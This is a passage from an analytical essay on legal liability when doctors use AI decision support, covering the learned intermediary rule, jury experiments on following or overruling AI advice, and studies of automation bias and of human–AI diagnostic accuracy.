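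A doctor can also review the basis of advice without being able to verify it. A doctor who reads the studies behind a list of cancer drugs can compare the advice with an independent source, but one who learns only that a model performed well on similar patients cannot. The statute's test is what the maker intends, so software can qualify even if busy doctors never review the basis of its advice.

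Evans and Pasquale's *Product Liability Suits for FDA-Regulated AI/ML Software* describes how a company could exploit this by labeling its software as suitable for independent review, and so avoid FDA regulation. The company could then argue that the software was a service, to which strict product liability does not apply. A doctor who relied mainly on the output would be using the software against its label, and the blame would fall on her. The paper discusses an earlier draft of the FDA's guidance, which gave the agency little basis for challenging such labels, though the current guidance gives it more.

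They also suggested using the label against the company. Under the Restatement, a product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design. If the maker intended doctors to be able to review the software's reasoning, the patient's lawyer could ask the doctor to explain that reasoning to the jury, and if the doctor could not, that would prove the defect.

A court might not accept that opacity is a manufacturing defect. Such defects usually affect individual items, such as a cracked bottle, whereas every copy of opaque software is equally opaque. A doctor's failure to explain the advice might also show only that she had not read the documentation.

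### When the doctor has little to add

The learned intermediary rule assumes that the doctor can contribute judgement that the maker and the patient lack. Several writers argue that AI undermines this assumption. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026), an article on misdiagnosis by generative AI, points out that a model can support wrong advice with a fluent chain of invented evidence. A doctor working under normal conditions is then less able than the developer to detect the failure. *Beyond Automation* (2026) considers the comparison between AI and drugs strained when a clinician cannot realistically verify how the system behaved.

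*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (2021) calls it a legal fiction that AI is only ever advisory. Doctors are unlikely to catch most of its errors in daily practice, especially if their employer has told them to use a system because it performs better than they do.

Doctors often can't verify what a drug will do either, which weakens this argument. Nobody could tell in advance whose eyes chloroquine would damage. The court in the Cornish case still thought a warning would be useful, because doctors who knew the symptoms could look out for them. The maker of an AI system could similarly say that doctors don't need to understand its calculations. They know the patient's other illnesses and wishes, which the system may not, and they can decide whether the system suits this patient. The doctors in *Sampson* could have made that decision knowing nothing about the software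 except the age group it was for.

Much therefore depends on what the maker tells the doctor. If the maker warns her that the system is unreliable in patients with kidney failure, she can disregard its advice for them, but a notice that it "may make mistakes" and that she should use her clinical judgement gives her almost nothing to act on.

The Restatement's test, whether health professionals are in a position to reduce the risk, fits this distinction well. On this reading, the rule would still protect makers for dangers that a doctor could reduce if warned, but not for plausible errors that no warning would help her catch. Courts have not yet settled whether the rule applies to AI in this way.

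Even if the maker lost this protection, patients might gain little, because the maker would then have to warn the patient, who is usually even less able than the doctor to spot an error. A claim for defective design could be more useful. Evans and Pasquale suggest that patients could sue over software trained on too few people like them, though these patients would usually have to show that the maker could reasonably have used better data. They also note that the maker's contract may require the hospital to bear the cost of claims, but cannot take away the patient's right to sue.

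Companies have defences that do not depend on the learned intermediary rule. Lanphear, a lawyer at Reed Smith, described several in an April 2026 article mainly about tools for patients. Companies can argue that AI provides a service, not a product, and point to disclaimers telling users not to rely on it. Lanphear thinks causation may be the strongest defence, because the outcome also depends on the patient's existing illness and what the user told the system. If a doctor used the tool, the company could also argue that her decision caused the harm.

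That last argument is less convincing if the company designed and sold the system for doctors to follow. Lanphear acknowledges that courts have been sceptical when a company blames users for relying on a product whose design encourages it. Courts are also increasingly willing to treat software as a product, as new EU rules already do.

### Advice that reaches the patient first

Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, distinguish AI that advises clinicians from AI that advises patients directly. If software in a hospital's records system suggests a dose, a doctor still stands between the software and the patient. They think the learned intermediary rule may therefore protect the developer from claims about inadequate warnings. However, they note that scholars doubt whether doctors can act as intermediaries when they cannot see the system's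 reasoning.

When a chatbot advises a patient at home, there is no doctor for its maker to warn, so the reason for the rule is gone. Etkin and Joralemon consider it unsettled whether strict liability, negligence or something else would apply instead. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge declined to dismiss claims that a chatbot was a defectively designed product, but the parties settled before an appeals court could review the decision. The FDA treats software that makes recommendations to patients as a medical device, and the exemption for decision support covers only software for professionals.

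Many patients already act on such advice. In a 2024 survey of 2,406 US adults cited by Etkin and Joralemon, 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those had changed their medication because of it. But when researchers asked ChatGPT whether patients could take Paxlovid, a Covid-19 treatment, with the heart drug verapamil, it reported no interaction, even though Paxlovid slows the breakdown of verapamil, which can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure.

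This also affects doctors who never use a chatbot. Suppose a patient stops taking a blood pressure drug on a chatbot's advice and does not mention it. The doctor, or the hospital's AI system, may then choose a treatment as if the patient were still taking the drug.

Etkin and Joralemon argue that ordinary malpractice law may come to require doctors to ask patients whether they have used a chatbot for advice about their medicines or symptoms. This is a prediction, not a rule from a decided case. US hospital accreditation standards already require clinicians to ask what patients are taking, but those questions may miss a drug that a patient has stopped or is thinking of starting. Patients may not mention using a chatbot unless asked. In the AMA's 2026 survey, 29% of physicians said no patient had ever told them about using AI, while 30% believed most of their patients used it. Asking takes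 a few seconds, so under Learned Hand's formula even a small chance of preventing a serious drug error would justify it.

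## Is a doctor negligent for following AI advice, or for rejecting it?

A doctor can harm a patient by following bad AI advice or by rejecting good advice. US courts had decided almost no cases of either kind by 2019. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) applies existing malpractice law to both situations. Its example is a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital uses an AI system to recommend doses of a chemotherapy drug. There are eight scenarios, because the AI may recommend the standard dose or an unusual one, it may be right or wrong about her, and the doctor may follow or reject the advice. The table assumes that only one of the two doses suits her, so a doctor who rejects wrong advice gives the right dose.

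| AI's advice | Right for this patient? | Doctor's response | Treatment given | Patient harmed? | Doctor liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Right | Follows | Standard | No | No |
| Standard | Right | Rejects | Unusual | Yes | **Yes** |
| Standard | Wrong | Follows | Standard | Yes | No |
| Standard | Wrong | Rejects | Unusual | No | No |
| Unusual | Right | Follows | Unusual | No | No |
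| Unusual | Right | Rejects | Standard | Yes | No |
| Unusual | Wrong | Follows | Unusual | Yes | **Yes** |
| Unusual | Wrong | Rejects | Standard | No | No |

The doctor is liable only if she gave unusual treatment and it harmed the patient, regardless of what the AI advised. Ridley reports in *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* that three scholars concluded that doctors who want to avoid liability should use AI as a "confirmatory tool" to support what they would have done anyway.

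If doctors are liable only for harm caused by departing from standard care, they have a reason to reject unusual AI advice, and rejecting it would waste much of what AI could offer. Suppose a system recommends an unusual dose for 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. Under this rule, a doctor who always follows the system harms 20 patients and is liable to all of them, while a doctor who always gives the standard dose harms 80 and is liable to none.

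Dai and Singh (2021), in *AI on Call*, describe doctors who prescribe the standard treatment as essentially immune from liability. This slightly overstates their protection, because courts occasionally find a standard practice careless, as the Washington court did in *Helling*. The standard can also change, and according to MedTech Dive, Price and his co-authors thought AI might eventually become part of it.

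### The chemotherapy experiments

When a malpractice case goes to trial in the United States, a jury usually decides whether the doctor was careless. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested whether potential jurors favour standard care as strongly as the 2019 analysis implies. In March 2020, the researchers recruited about 2,000 US adults and showed each person one of four versions of the chemotherapy case. The AI recommended either the standard 900 milligrams every three weeks or an unusual 4,500 milligrams, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. The researchers analysed 1,356 responses, and most of the people they excluded had failed comprehension questions.

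In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide whether a doctor was careless. The paper came out in September 2026, but its data are from 2023 and 2024.

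Average ratings for how reasonable the doctor's decision was, with higher numbers better for the doctor:

| Doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard advice | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected standard advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted unusual advice | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
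| Rejected unusual advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints the German physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

All four groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected standard advice. Any theory would predict this, since that doctor went against both the AI and normal practice. Unusual advice is a better test because it puts the AI and normal practice in conflict. If only standard care mattered, participants should have rated the doctor who rejected the 4,500 milligrams as much more reasonable than the one who gave them. In 2020, participants slightly preferred the doctor who gave them, and in the later groups the difference was too small to be statistically significant.

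Tobia and colleagues concluded that people give a doctor credit both for following the AI's advice and for providing standard care. When the AI recommends nonstandard care, the doctor can earn credit for only one of these, and the two count about equally. This evidence suggests that a doctor who rejects such advice gains little protection by doing so.

Both papers describe the ratings for accepting and rejecting unusual advice as equivalent, but their test ruled out only differences larger than half a standard deviation, or roughly 0.7 to 0.9 points on this scale. The German physicians could therefore moderately prefer accepting unusual advice, but the study was too small to confirm this.

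Tacconelli and colleagues also present their US results as a successful replication. The pattern recurred, but the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points to 0.71. The two studies recruited through different survey companies, so the drop may not mean that attitudes changed.

The German physicians were more lenient than either group of laypeople, and they rated accepting unusual advice as highly as accepting standard advice. According to the paper, they gave weight to both the AI and standard care, like everyone else, but a simpler rule, that a doctor should follow the AI, fits their answers about equally well. Only about 60 physicians read each version, all from academic hospitals, and few may have had the court experience that a German judge would look for in an expert.

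Because the patient was always harmed, the AI was wrong whenever the doctor followed it and right whenever the doctor rejected it. Participants may have judged the doctor more harshly for rejecting advice that the doctor could not have known was correct. Real jurors would have the same problem. A patient whose doctor was right to overrule the AI has no injury to sue over, so most overrides that reach court are mistaken ones.

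### Radiologists who overrule the AI

The chemotherapy studies had no version without AI, so they could not show whether accepting the advice protects doctors or rejecting it exposes them to liability. Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and his colleagues included such a version in an experiment that *NEJM AI* published in June 2025.

In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein explains that the participants were members of the public. They read about a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in a stroke patient's brain or an abnormality in a patient's chest. Xi and Shroff (2025), in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence (AI)*, report 1,334 participants and describe the chest case as lung cancer. Participants had to say whether the radiologist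 had met the duty of care, and a "no" counted as siding with the patient.

In the brain case, 56.3% sided with the patient when the radiologist used no AI. The figure was 50.0% when the AI had also missed the bleeding, and 72.9% when the AI had found it. In the cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient's family when the AI had found the abnormality, compared with about 64% or 65% in the other two groups.

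There was no significant difference in either case between using no AI and using one that made the same mistake. An AI that agreed with the radiologist therefore gave little protection, while one that disagreed did considerable damage. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty". It suggests that the gap in the chemotherapy studies may also come more from a penalty for rejecting advice than from a reward for accepting it, although missing a finding on a scan differs from choosing a dose.

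The researchers told some participants the AI's error rate. When the AI had also missed the abnormality, they said that only 1% of the scans it cleared were really abnormal. The share siding with the patient fell to 34.0% in the brain case and 56.4% in the cancer case. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI is always right, and that seeing an error rate reminds them it isn't. Another possible explanation is that a 1% error rate made it seem reasonable to trust the AI's all-clear.

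When the AI had found the abnormality, the researchers told some participants that half of its alarms were false. This also made them more sympathetic to the radiologist, but a patient's lawyer could use the same figure against her. If half the alarms are false, 50 of every 100 flagged scans show real bleeding. Suppose a radiologist reads all 100, misses 10% of the bleeds, and correctly clears 90% of the scans without one. She clears 5 scans with bleeding and 45 without, so one in ten of the patients she clears is bleeding. That is a serious risk for a stroke patient who may be about to receive a clot-dissolving drug. If she had known the error rate before deciding, she might have had a reason to ask a colleague to look.

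### One reading or two

In March 2026 the same group published another experiment in *Nature Health*, using the brain case. The AI correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient received the clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, and in the other the radiologist read it both before and after seeing that result.

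According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the preprint of the study, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist read it twice. The lower figure is close to the 56.3% in the earlier experiment when the radiologist used no AI. Reading the scan twice seems to have removed most of the disadvantage to the radiologist of using AI.

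The study can't show whether the difference came from the number of readings or from the radiologist forming an opinion before seeing the AI's. It also didn't test two readings when the AI had missed the bleeding too. The second reading didn't help this patient, because the radiologist made the same mistake again.

Bernstein told AJMC (2026), a managed care journal, that reading scans twice takes practices longer but should reduce liability when a radiologist misses something. His co-author Grayson Baird said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists who fear the consequences of disagreeing with the AI may order extra scans and tests, leaving patients worried and paying some of the expense.

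### From mock jurors to real verdicts

Researchers use invented cases because they have few real ones. Most malpractice claims settle privately, and those that go to trial take years. In *Sampson*, the Alabama case about the heart test, the court revived the claims against the two doctors without deciding whether they had been careless.

Experiments like these are good for showing that a single fact changes people's judgement, because participants are randomly assigned to read different versions of a case. They are much less useful for predicting how often doctors would lose in court. More than half of the participants sided with the stroke patient even when the radiologist used no AI, whereas US doctors win most malpractice trials. Real jurors spend days on a case, deliberate together and hear experts from both sides. In the chemotherapy case, one of those experts would surely have discussed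 the dose, which was five times the standard.

A US judge can also end a case before trial if no reasonable jury could find the doctor careless. A doctor who rejected unusual advice and clearly gave standard care might win at that stage, however jurors would have judged her. The 2019 analysis could be right about the law even though the experiments contradict its view of jurors. Most patients and insurers settle, but they bargain with both the judge's possible ruling and a possible jury verdict in mind.

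In England, a judge decides medical negligence claims without a jury. The German physicians are probably a better guide than the American laypeople to how experts would advise that judge, but only 248 physicians took part, and they assessed a single case.

The experiments also leave out how likely the harm was. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor's risk of liability depends on both the chance of harming the patient and the chance of losing the case if that happens. Suppose a doctor has strong reasons to think the AI is wrong about a certain kind of patient. If she follows it, she will harm 40 of every 100 such patients and lose 30% of the resulting cases, for a total of 12 losses. If she overrules it, she will harm 5 and lose 60% of the cases, for a total of 3. Overruling the AI therefore gives her a much lower risk of liability, even though jurors are twice as likely to find against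 her in each case.

### Must a doctor defer to a better machine?

Legal scholars disagree about whether a doctor should have to follow a machine that is right more often than she is. Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau argued in 2019 that once machines are demonstrably better at diagnosis, "malpractice law will require the use of the superior technology" in some fields.

If a validated system finds cancers that doctors miss, and consulting it costs little, a doctor is careless not to consult it, even if most of her colleagues don't either. Learned Hand reasoned similarly in the case of the tugs without radios.

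A duty to consult an AI system implies a duty to follow its recommendations only if doctors usually make things worse when they overrule a system that outperforms them. An August 2026 essay in *JAMA*, co-written by the technology investor Vinod Khosla, argued roughly this. According to Medical Economics, the essay concluded that when AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it also outperforms humans and AI working together.

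Patients may do better if a doctor always defers to the AI, even if she knows things it doesn't. Suppose the doctor and the AI disagree about 100 patients, and the AI is right about 80 of them, the doctor about 15, and neither about 5. If the doctor always defers, 20 patients get the wrong treatment. If she never does, 85 do. To improve on the AI, she has to overrule it more often when she is right than when it is right. If she overrules it 20 times, and is right about 10 of those patients while the AI is right about the other 10, 20 patients still get the wrong treatment. The argument for deferring therefore depends heavily on whether doctors can tell when the AI is wrong.

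Berz argues that an AI system's better average record can't create a duty to defer to it. A system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor, or may do badly on a particular patient. Patients with rare conditions, or from groups that the training data barely covered, could bear most of the errors even as overall results improved. The doctor can seldom judge whether the data suited her patients.

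Under Berz's proposal, a doctor would have to justify rejecting an AI system's recommendation only if using the system for that patient was lawful and appropriate, and she could understand in clinical terms why it made the recommendation. A body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance in England, would also need to have endorsed the system. Even then, she could reject the recommendation if, for example, the patient differed from those the system was designed for or there was evidence of bias in its training data. In discussing when doctors must use such tools at all, Berz adds that unease alone would not justify declining to use them.

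The point about individual doctors is weaker than it looks, because negligence law compares a doctor with a reasonable member of the profession, not with herself. An outstanding radiologist may have good grounds for trusting her own reading over the machine's, but an average one can't rely on that argument, and a poor one has the most reason to defer.

The requirement that a doctor understand the recommendation is more debatable. Under it, doctors would never have a duty to follow a system nobody can interpret, however thoroughly researchers had validated it. Yet a doctor who ignored a dangerously high potassium result because she couldn't explain how the analyser worked would clearly be careless. Berz answers that an accountable doctor must be able to give reasons that other people can follow. But a doctor also gives such a reason when she says that the system has been right more often than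 she has about similar patients and that she saw no warning sign.

The two positions often lead to the same result. Under either, a doctor could be criticised for overruling a validated, endorsed and intelligible system on a hunch. They differ over advice that nobody can explain, such as the recommendation to give the sepsis patient less fluid. Berz would leave that decision to the doctor, but warns against blindly trusting opaque advice when a life is at stake. On the opposing view, the doctor should follow the advice once researchers have shown that the system does better than doctors with such patients. Berz's article doesn't cover generative AI, and it is hard to see how NICE could endorse a chatbot's answers to every question a doctor might ask.

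For now, there is no general duty to follow AI advice. Gerke's team questioned 18 surgeons from the United States and the European Union in focus groups (Medical Economics, 2025). The surgeons didn't regard AI as part of the current standard of care, though many expected it to become part of it. The radiologist Saurabh Jha told MDedge that if using AI to look for blood clots in the lungs became standard, a doctor who missed a clot without using it could be at legal risk.

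The chemotherapy experiment suggests that jurors might move in the same direction. Tobia and colleagues also asked participants whether most doctors would have made the same decision, and the answers followed a similar pattern. The researchers predict that the legal incentive to accept AI advice will grow as AI use becomes more common.

Records could be very important in such a dispute. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), a ferry company had not carried out the noise measurements required of it as an employer, and the English Court of Appeal held this against the company when weighing the claimant's evidence. Berz suggests that courts could treat a hospital the same way if it failed to keep an AI system's output, or a note of how the doctor weighed it, when it should have done so.

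### Knowing when to overrule

In a 2025 viewpoint article in *JAMA Health Forum*, Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers wrote that hospitals expect doctors to use AI to reduce errors but leave them to decide when to overrule it, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025). Doctors can err by trusting AI too much and accepting bad advice, or by trusting it too little and rejecting good advice. Patil and colleagues called this "an immense, almost superhuman, burden". They cited research in which people considered the doctor more liable for a bad outcome than the hospital, the AI company or the regulator.

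Patil and Myers both called the expectation unrealistic. In McCombs School of Business' *Who's to Blame When AI Makes a Medical Error?* (2025), Myers compared it to asking pilots to design their aircraft while flying them. The comparison is slightly unfair, because doctors have always had to decide when to trust a test or a colleague. But they usually know when a familiar test tends to go wrong, whereas doctors often tell Myers that they don't know when or why the AI is right or wrong.

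The paper recommends that hospitals take on more of this work. They could give doctors checklists for assessing AI advice, let them practise on simulated patients, and track real patients' outcomes. After several hundred overrides, a hospital might find that doctors who overruled the AI because of a kidney result were usually right, while those who did so because the advice felt wrong were usually mistaken. That finding would be far more useful to a doctor than an overall accuracy figure.

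Such records would be easiest to interpret for diagnoses, because a later scan or biopsy often shows who was right. Treatment is harder to judge. If a doctor rejects the AI's advice and the sepsis patient dies, the hospital can't observe whether the patient would have survived with less fluid. It would have to compare many similar patients, and that comparison could mislead because the patients whose doctors overruled the AI may have been sicker to begin with.

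## Can professionals tell when AI advice is wrong?

Suppose an AI system and a doctor answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture. The AI is right 95% of the time and the doctor 80%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the doctor is no more likely to be wrong on questions the AI gets wrong than on any others.

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
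|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 760 | 190 |
| **AI wrong** | 40 | 10 |

The doctor and the AI disagree about 230 X-rays. The AI is right about 190 and the doctor about 40. If the doctor always keeps her own view, 80% of the final answers are right. If she always defers, 95% are. To do better than that, she must override the AI in more cases where it is wrong than where it is right, even though it is wrong in only 40 of the 230.

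It is hard to overrule the AI selectively enough to improve on its accuracy. Suppose she overrules it in 30 of the 40 disagreements where she is right, but also in 40 of the 190 where the AI is right. She ends up with 940 right answers, ten fewer than if she had never overruled it. To get more right answers than the AI alone, she must be more than 4.75 times as likely to overrule it in disagreements where it is wrong as in those where it is right. If the AI's accuracy rose to 99%, she would be right in only 8 disagreements and the AI in 198, so she would have to be almost 25 times as likely.

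Overrides work best when the doctor has information the AI lacks. In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that may reliably predict that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, but which anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, use "broken leg" for any case in which a person correctly spots an algorithm's error. They show mathematically that a person and an AI together can outperform either alone only if one corrects the other's mistakes often enough. In clinical data they also found a "dominance trap", in which people correct an AI less when it is much stronger than they are, so its remaining errors go uncorrected.

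### Shared errors

In practice, doctors and AI systems tend to find the same cases hard. A faint fracture is faint for both, and both may have learned from the same textbooks. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give a formula for how often both are wrong:

P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

Here e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. If the doctor errs on 20% of X-rays, the AI errs on 5%, and the correlation is 0.3, both are wrong about 36 of 1,000 X-rays, instead of the 10 expected if their errors were independent. When they disagree, the doctor is right in 14 cases and the AI in 164. For her overrides to fix as many errors as they introduce, she must be almost 12 times as likely to overrule the AI when it is wrong as when it is right. At a correlation of about 0.46, she is wrong every time the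 AI is, so overruling it cannot help.

Agreement between the doctor and the AI also becomes less reassuring when their errors are correlated. If the errors are independent, 1.3% of the answers they agree on are wrong. That share rises to 4.4% if the correlation is 0.3.

Evidence is mixed on how much the real errors of AI models and professionals overlap. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, tested 42 orthopaedic physicians and an AI model on 40 rare diseases. The model got four wrong, and the senior and less experienced physicians, as groups, both missed the same four. But *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* found that when a language model failed to list the right diagnosis, individual physicians still named it in 30% to 38% of cases. Those models missed at least a third of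 the diagnoses, and better models' errors may be harder for physicians to catch.

The way a doctor asks for advice can create shared errors too. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 70 US physicians, some of whom entered their own diagnoses along with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's view. Even so, in 48% of a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. A physician may therefore take the AI's agreement as confirmation when it is only repeating her diagnoses.

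### When the advice is wrong

In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan gave 44 physicians six written cases and the option of consulting ChatGPT's recommendations. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, those given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

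These scores cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the errors didn't affect scores in the other three, they lowered scores by about 28 points in each case that had one. The trial didn't include physicians working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. An AI that is wrong half the time is unusually bad, and physicians who used one for long might learn to distrust it.

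Two experiments from 2023 had found similar effects with older kinds of AI. In one, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues showed US clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure. Working alone, the clinicians diagnosed 73.0% correctly. Advice from a deliberately biased AI model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Even the very experienced radiologists followed many wrong suggestions that they would probably have rejected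 from a trainee.

Planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than real ones. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used errors that an AI system made on its own. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 dermatology questions, saw the AI's answers with their sources, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

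The X-ray calculation can be repeated with this study's figures. In 171 of the 736 decisions, the physician was at first wrong and the AI right. In 48, the physician was right and the AI wrong. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 (65%), but failed to adopt the AI's in 61 of the 171 (36%), so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent. To do better than they would have by always deferring to the AI, they needed to be more than 3.6 times as likely to resist a wrong answer as a right one. They were only 1.8 times as likely, so they would have done better by always deferring, which would have made them right about 87.5% of the time.

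Rejecting good advice was the bigger problem in a trial on kidney disease. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, studied 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists. Participants corrected only 85 of the 178 answers that they first got wrong and the AI got right. Of 69 answers that were right at first, they changed only one after seeing a wrong suggestion. However, the 69 seem to include the answers that the AI confirmed, so this result is weak evidence of how often participants resisted bad advice.

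In a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, an AI model outperformed most of them, but access to it didn't improve their average accuracy. According to the conference report *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the study, attributed this to "automation neglect", meaning the radiologists gave the AI's output too little weight. The AI helped most when its confidence was high and the radiologist was unsure.

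In breast screening, radiologists may scrutinise an AI more closely than a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists review mammograms that an AI or another radiologist had already marked. The odds that they corrected a wrong reading were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Most of these corrections removed false alarms. Across AI and human first readings, the reviewers dismissed 193 of 394 false alarms but found the cancer in only 20 of the 52 readings that had missed one. Unlike a false alarm, a missed cancer has no mark on the image to show the reviewer where to look.

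The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A doctor who expects to explain her decision may check the AI's advice more carefully, but she may also defer to it, since mock jurors punish radiologists for missing what an AI has found.

Almost all this evidence comes from written cases or stored images. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) identified 4,609 published studies of language models in clinical medicine, of which only 19 were prospective randomised trials using data from real patients. In one trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, the researchers could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This suggests that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot's assessments,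 but their notes would also have looked similar if they had ignored good advice.

### Do doctors with AI outperform AI alone?

In four recent studies, doctors did better with AI than without it, but in none of them did they outperform the AI working alone.

| Cases | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| General medicine | 75% | 82% or 85% | 90% |
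| Dermatology | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Rare orthopaedic diseases, senior physicians | 58.7% | 83.3% | 90% |

The studies scored answers differently, so the percentages are comparable only within a row. In the general medicine trial, by Everett and colleagues, the difference between AI alone and doctors with AI was not statistically significant. The doctors scored 85% if they saw the AI's answer first and 82% if they gave their own first.

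In an earlier trial using the same general medicine cases, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 gave physicians no significant advantage over conventional reference works, although the model alone did much better than the physicians. Those physicians used a standard chatbot however they liked, whereas Everett and colleagues built a version that compared its diagnoses with the physician's and pointed out where they differed. This may explain why their version helped more, though the later participants had also used AI more often.

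The largest meta-analysis, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on many kinds of work, including medicine. People working with generative AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized gain. Only 171 of the results also measured AI working alone, and in these the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual results may contain errors. However, the researchers' conventional analysis in 2024 found the same pattern in 106 mostly different experiments.

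According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the 2024 analysis also found that people working with AI did 0.46 standard deviations better than either alone when the person was better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A skilled person can pick out what is useful in a weaker tool's advice, but finding the errors in a stronger tool's advice is harder.

The gains in medicine are less certain. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2025) combined 15 studies of 498 physicians and found an average improvement of 0.20 standard deviations over working without AI. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only two suitable studies that measured accuracy directly. Their estimate was too imprecise to rule out either great harm or great benefit.

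Some combinations of people and AI do outperform either alone. In an experiment on managing stock, described in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people working with a language model earned about 10% more than the better of the two did alone. *Human–AI collectives* found that a language model's diagnoses became more accurate when combined with one physician's. A formula merged the two ranked lists, so the physician didn't choose between them. The physicians evidently knew things that the models didn't. In the trials where doctors made the final decision, they lost much of that advantage because they also overruled the AI when it was right.

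The label "AI alone" is also slightly misleading, because in these studies someone had already examined the patient, ordered the tests and written up the findings. A doctor in a clinic has to decide what to ask and may notice that the patient looks much sicker than the record suggests. Written cases leave out this kind of broken-leg knowledge, so the trials probably understate what doctors can add.

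### Can explanations expose an error?

Explanations would help doctors decide when to overrule an AI if wrong advice came with visibly worse reasons. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. Some worked without AI. The others received one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, which were a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

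Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. A ranked list did not significantly improve accuracy. The paper concludes that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the AI's errors.

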